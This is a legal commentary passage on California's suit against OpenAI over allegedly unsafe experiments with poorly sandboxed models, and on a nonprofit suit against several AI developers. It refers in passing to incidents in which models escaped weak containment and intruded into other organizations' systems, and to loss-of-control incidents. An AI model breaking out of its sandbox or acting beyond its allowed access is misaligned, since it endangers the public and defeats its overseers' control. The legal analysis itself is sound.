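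In his introduction to the complaint, Bonta explains at length why the experiments were dangerous but hardly mentions why customers would care about them when choosing a chatbot. He does not say there that anyone subscribed, or gave an agent more access, because of the assurances. He most wants to protect governments, businesses and individuals who use internet-connected computers, and he argues that they should not have to pay to defend themselves against AI companies' "unsafe experiments". *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's press release announcing the suit, makes the same point in its summary.

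Most of those people are not OpenAI's customers, and some have never used AI. Their interest in containment is a good reason for a state to sue, but it isn't evidence about purchases. The documents Bonta is seeking might provide some. He complains that OpenAI has so far given him only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some of the incidents to outsiders. If any of those messages went to business customers, the customers' replies could show whether they reconsidered their contracts or limited what OpenAI's agents could do.

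### Whether California has to prove materiality

California can probably win much of what it wants without proving that containment matters to any subscriber. Attorney General Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the Unfair Competition Law as having "broad, sweeping language" that covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Materiality plays a different role in each of these three grounds.

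OpenAI could most easily contest materiality on the "fraudulent" ground, but the *Johnson & Johnson* decision left open whether a public prosecutor seeking penalties has to prove materiality even on that ground.

The state can prove an "unfair" practice without proving a false statement. Courts have used several tests of unfairness, including a well-known one that weighs a practice's harm against its benefits. Bonta could argue that testing dangerous models in a weak sandbox gained OpenAI little and exposed many other people to attack, and that argument would depend little on customers' preferences.

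On the "unlawful" ground, whether materiality matters depends on which other law the state accuses OpenAI of breaking. Materiality would matter in some form under SB 53's ban on false statements, but not under a law against public nuisances.

Bonta separately alleges public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. A factory that lets poisonous smoke drift over a town can be a nuisance even if it has never advertised. The argument against OpenAI is that its experiments endanger everyone who uses a networked computer. OpenAI could dispute whether a handful of intrusions into other organizations' systems interferes with the public's rights, but it could not defeat this claim by proving that its customers don't care about safety.

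The complaint's caption does not cite the state's False Advertising Law, which suggests that selling is not central to the case. The case could still involve advertising, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading advertising.

Money is one likely reason for Bonta to allege deception, even if the state doesn't need to prove materiality. He is asking for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the judge found OpenAI's experiments unfair and counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

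Suppose instead that the judge found the containment claim deceptive and counted visits to the web pages that carried it, as the trial judge did with Johnson & Johnson's pages about surgical mesh. With a hypothetical 100,000 visits, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. The judge could set a lower amount and probably would. But the possibility gives California a strong reason to pursue the deception theory and OpenAI a strong reason to insist that the state prove materiality.

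Materiality would also become relevant again if the judge considered refunds. California wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and any profits from the alleged violations. If a subscriber would have paid the same price for ChatGPT after reading an honest account of its experiments, the false assurance did not cause her to pay. The state could therefore prove a violation without evidence about buyers but still need that evidence to recover much of what they paid.

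Bonta may care most about an order to change how OpenAI runs its experiments, which would not depend on any of this. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI has promised to keep working with his office on industry-wide safety standards, so the two sides might settle before a judge rules on materiality. A settlement would, like *Nomi*, leave an enforcer's theory but no court decision.

### The nonprofits who believe the warnings

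On November 12, four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in the same court, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits quote the companies' predictions of catastrophe and agree with them ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong"), whereas Bonta accuses OpenAI of making its experiments sound safer than they were.

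As they introduce it, their case is that the developers' systems are dangerous, not that the developers deceived anyone. They argue that the developers don't fully understand their systems, can't reliably control them and should not be allowed to continue as they are, and they want an injunction. This argument doesn't depend on whether a false safety claim led a customer to buy Claude or ChatGPT, or on whether such a claim was material.

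It also makes sense for these groups not to allege deception, because private plaintiffs in California generally have to show reliance, and it would be strange for the groups to say they had trusted companies they consider a threat to humanity. Even without a deception claim, they have to show that they lost money or property, which Bonta does not.

The nonprofits sued five developers at once and described loss-of-control incidents at several of them, which lends some support to OpenAI's reply that the problem is industry-wide. That reply would be less useful in the nonprofits' own case, where a danger common to every developer is a reason to stop them all.

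The nonprofits' suit may prompt the companies to make new claims that could be challenged under deception law. A company accused of being unable to control its models would naturally defend itself by explaining publicly how well it controls them. Its lawyers' arguments in court are unlikely to support a consumer deception case, but a statement to reporters or a post on its website could. If OpenAI or Anthropic assured worried customers that its experiments were secure, it would be making a new containment claim to people who had just read a lawsuit about what could happen if that claim were false.
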